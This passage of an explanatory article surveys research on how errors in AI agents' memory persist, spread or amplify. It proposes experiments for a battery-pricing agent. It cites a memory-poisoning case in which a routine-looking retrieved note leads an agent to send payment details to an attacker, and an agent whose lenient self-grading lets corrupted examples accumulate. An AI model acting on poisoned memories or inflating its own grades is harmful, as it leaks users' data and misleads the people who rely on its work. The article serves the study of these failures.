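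To find the note responsible, the developer can neutralize one note at a time. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's state just before an action, rewrites one retrieved memory to remove the suspect content, and continues with the same random seed. In its example, an agent retrieves five memories while booking a flight. The most suspicious-looking memory is harmless, but a routine-looking one causes the agent to send the payment details to an attacker, and only rewriting that one prevents the leak. Testing five memories takes five reruns, and the method could still miss two notes that contain the same mistake, since either could cause the failure without the other. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies a similar test to steps instead of notes, by redrawing one step of a recorded run and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

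Swapping histories tests whether an agent's behavior depends on what its history contains or only on having one. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) gave robots the history from another episode with the opposite target. Their behavior shifted toward that episode's target, even though it was wrong for their current task.

### Adding memory and taking it away

Giving notes to a fresh agent and deleting them from an experienced one may not have equal and opposite effects, just as switching X's algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on. Liang and colleagues tested giving notes to a fresh agent, and Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a partial version of deleting them from an experienced one.

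Tallam's agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam rewrote this description to make the agent decisive and let it save memories of users who preferred fast, confident answers, then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how decisive the agent was on five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description, and 5.4 with the original description restored, so about 68% of the shift remained.

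Tallam calls this a ratchet, but the users' preferences could explain it. An agent that kept its careful description throughout might have saved the same preferences and also scored 5.4. The experiment had no such control group. It also didn't include deleting the memories to see whether they were sustaining the change.

### How long an influence lasts

Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured a forgetting time for YouTube's sidebar. The developer could do the same for the battery agent by deleting the misleading notes and counting the briefings until its error rate came within, say, 1 point of the rate for a copy that never had them. Later notes and spreadsheets based on the deleted notes would remain, so the count would include any time they prolonged the deleted notes' influence.

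Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured something close to this in simulated 15-turn conversations. On turn 3, the assistant gave either a correct answer or a wrong one with nearly the same wording. The wrong answer could affect later turns by entering the assistant's memory or by shaping the user's next question. The researchers ran four versions of each conversation, in which the error could spread through memory only, the question only, both, or neither.

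When the error took both routes, the assistant's next answer contained it more often than in the error-free version, by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo 3 7B. By the twelfth turn after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. On average, each turn kept about 80% of the previous turn's effect, so this error was dying out.

Part of that decline probably came from conversations moving on to other subjects. The error lasted longer when the researchers asked directly about the planted fact, so a developer who watched only ordinary answers could easily conclude that the agent had forgotten an error that a direct question would bring back. An error faded steadily from a memory the assistant rewrote after every turn, but persisted in one that kept each exchange as a separate entry.

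Xiao and colleagues also tried removing the error from Qwen's conversations three turns after planting it. Restoring a clean memory reduced the remaining effect by 70%, restoring the conversation reduced it by 28%, and restoring both reduced it by 98%. The first two reductions add up almost exactly to the third, so memory and conversation overlapped very little, unlike the notes and briefings in the invented example.

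### Self-chosen and assigned inputs

Researchers studying YouTube struggled to separate what viewers wanted from what the site offered. The battery agent's developer could have an experienced copy and a fresh copy of the agent each choose ten pages, then have fresh copies write briefings from both sets. Any difference in errors beyond chance would come from the choice of pages. If the experienced copy also wrote briefings from both sets, the developer could see whether its notes change how it reads pages as well as which pages it picks.

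*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that search with models that simply receive the documents. The comparison is imperfect because the models that don't search get full texts instead of snippets, spend no steps opening them, and see some of them in a different order. In a better-controlled design, the researchers insert ten failed steps into an agent's history and compare the results with those from an empty history and from a neutral history of the same shape and length. They need the neutral history to tell the effect of failure from the effect of having more to read. They also describe identical work as either the agent's own or someone else's, which could show whether agents trust notes more because they wrote them.

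### From influence to amplification

The 10 added points in the invented example show that the agent's history influences its work, but not that errors lead to more errors. One misleading note could keep the gap between the experienced and fresh copies at 10 points from the first week to the twelfth. With a gain of 1.5, the gap could instead grow from 2 points to 3, 4.5, 6.8 and 10.1. A test in the final week alone would find a gap of about 10 points in both cases. Showing amplification therefore requires evidence that the gap grows over repeated passes in which the agent works, saves notes and rereads them.

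Even a growing gap could have a cause other than feedback. For example, wrong prices would pile up in the notes if the trade newsletter published new mistakes every week. To rule this out, the developer could start two identical copies of the agent, plant a small error in one, and give both the same tasks and web pages. The newsletter's new mistakes would reach both copies, so on average they would not widen the gap between them. The developer could then estimate the gain by dividing one week's gap by the previous week's, as long as error rates stayed well below 100%. The developer could also run a third copy that starts with the planted error but discards its new notes. If the gap grew only for the copy that kept its new notes, the loop through the notes would be responsible.

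*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to measuring a gain. Its agent answers database questions, grades its own answers, and learns from a memory of supposed successes. With a clean memory, it got 32% of questions wrong. The error rate e rose with the corrupted share p of the examples it retrieved:

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

The agent's grader accepted 76% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If the agent saves the answers it accepts, the corrupted share of new examples is

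new p = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

This formula has a fixed point at 0.45, the same value the paper calculates. If corrupted examples had no effect on later answers, the share would be 0.28, so feedback raises it considerably. But the gain near the fixed point is about 0.38, which is below 1, so the corruption stops growing. Retrieving eight examples instead of four raised the slope in the first formula from 0.38 to 0.44, but the gain is still far below 1.

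### Planting an error and following it

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, had models keep a running total of purchases. At each step, the model read a note of at most 200 characters from the previous step, learned about one more purchase, and gave the new total. The notes kept the total but dropped the individual purchases. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first step. In chains of eight steps, Llama 3.1 8B then gave an average of 7.3 wrong totals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.0. Identical chains without the planted error produced no wrong totals, so repeated note-taking alone did not cause errors in this task.

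Kwon describes the error as spreading, because chains of four steps had only 3 wrong totals. But a running total includes every earlier amount, so if the first subtotal is $9 too high, every later total will also be $9 too high. The number of wrong totals will rise even though the size of the error stays the same. Kwon's result is strong evidence of retention. To show amplification, Kwon would have to find that the error grew at each step.

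Planted errors may also mislead a model more often than natural ones. When a note included a planted wrong total but not the purchases, Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. With ten notes containing its own miscalculations, it declined every time. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a true rate of 17% would still produce no wrong answers in ten attempts about one time in six.

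In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated the effect of a planted error from the noise of rerunning a conversation. They studied an assistant that remembers text and images, and changed a fact in its memory for each of 133 questions it had answered correctly. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. The assistant answered 45% of the questions incorrectly after the false edits and 2% after the reordering. By the end of the conversations, 80% of the false values were still in memory.

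The errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did. Jiang and colleagues also planted other kinds of error, such as missing facts. Of the 267 wrong answers that followed, 209 became correct when the researchers corrected only the planted error. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred with the harmless edit, so without these checks the researchers would have wrongly blamed the planted errors for about a fifth of the wrong answers.

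Wang and colleagues say that an error propagates when it affects later behavior, and reproduces when that effect enters a new stored rule. The studies by Kwon, Jiang and Xiao mainly measure propagation and persistence. False notes would multiply only if each one led, on average, to more than one new false note over its lifetime. Researchers could plant one false note in an agent and count how many more false notes it writes, including notes about other subjects, than a matched copy without the planted note.

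### Counting independent runs

Chen and colleagues tested agents that reread their own answers about invented companies. Five models running for 150 steps each produced 750 data points for every starting point, but the researchers found that they had far fewer independent observations. Their random seed, a number that sets a program's random choices, also selected the company and its false figure, which together affected the outcome much more than the choice of model did. Running five models on one seed therefore largely repeated the same measurement.

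If m models share each of s seeds, and ρ is the correlation between models on the same seed, then

effective number of runs = s × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With nine seeds, Chen and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.69. The denominator, called the design effect, was therefore 3.75. Five models on one seed carried as much information as 5 / 3.75 = 1.33 independent runs, and all 45 runs together carried as much as 12 independent runs.

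A small study can miss this problem. With three seeds, the choice of seed appeared to explain 2% of the variation in outcomes, but with nine it explained 69%. None of Gemma 3 27B's first three stores ended up mostly false, but 30 of 44 did in a larger experiment with the same settings.

Steps within a run aren't independent either, because each answer enters the store that later answers draw on, so a run of 150 steps gives only one observation of where a store ends up. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the final outcomes should vary if the composition of the store were the only link between answers. Under that assumption, starting with a store eight times as large should have reduced the spread by a factor of 2.83, but the spread fell by a factor of only 1.07. They don't know what else links the answers.

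Researchers can avoid most of the penalty by comparing two conditions on the same seed, since an unusually difficult company then affects both. In one such comparison, the design effect was between 1.14 and 1.47. The battery agent's developer should likewise give every copy the same requests and compare them request by request. If the prices were clustered as strongly as Chen and colleagues' runs, a comparison between copies with different requests would need about 525 prices per copy instead of 140, or 3.75 times as many. That ratio is specific to their experiment, and even there the correlation varied widely between pairs of models.

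### Months of real use

These studies follow an error for eight steps, 12 turns or 150 answers about a single fact. Kwon says the study did not test the memory of an assistant or agent in real long-term use, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know how often deployed memory stores behave like theirs. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so they could not measure how several errors interact. Over several months, an agent would accumulate many errors, users would correct some of them, and the web pages it reads would change.

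The power company could measure the gain under these conditions by running pairs of battery agents on the same daily requests and planting a minor error in one agent's notes in each pair. Every week, it would give copies of both agents the same test questions and then discard the copies, so that the test didn't add to the agents' memories. Both agents would have to switch to any new model on the same day. Chen and colleagues' stores often ended up at opposite extremes, so the company would probably need dozens of pairs. It would also have to keep its traders from seeing briefings written by the agents with planted errors. This would remove part of the loop from the experiment, because the traders could no longer act on a wrong price or repeat it where the agent might find it again.
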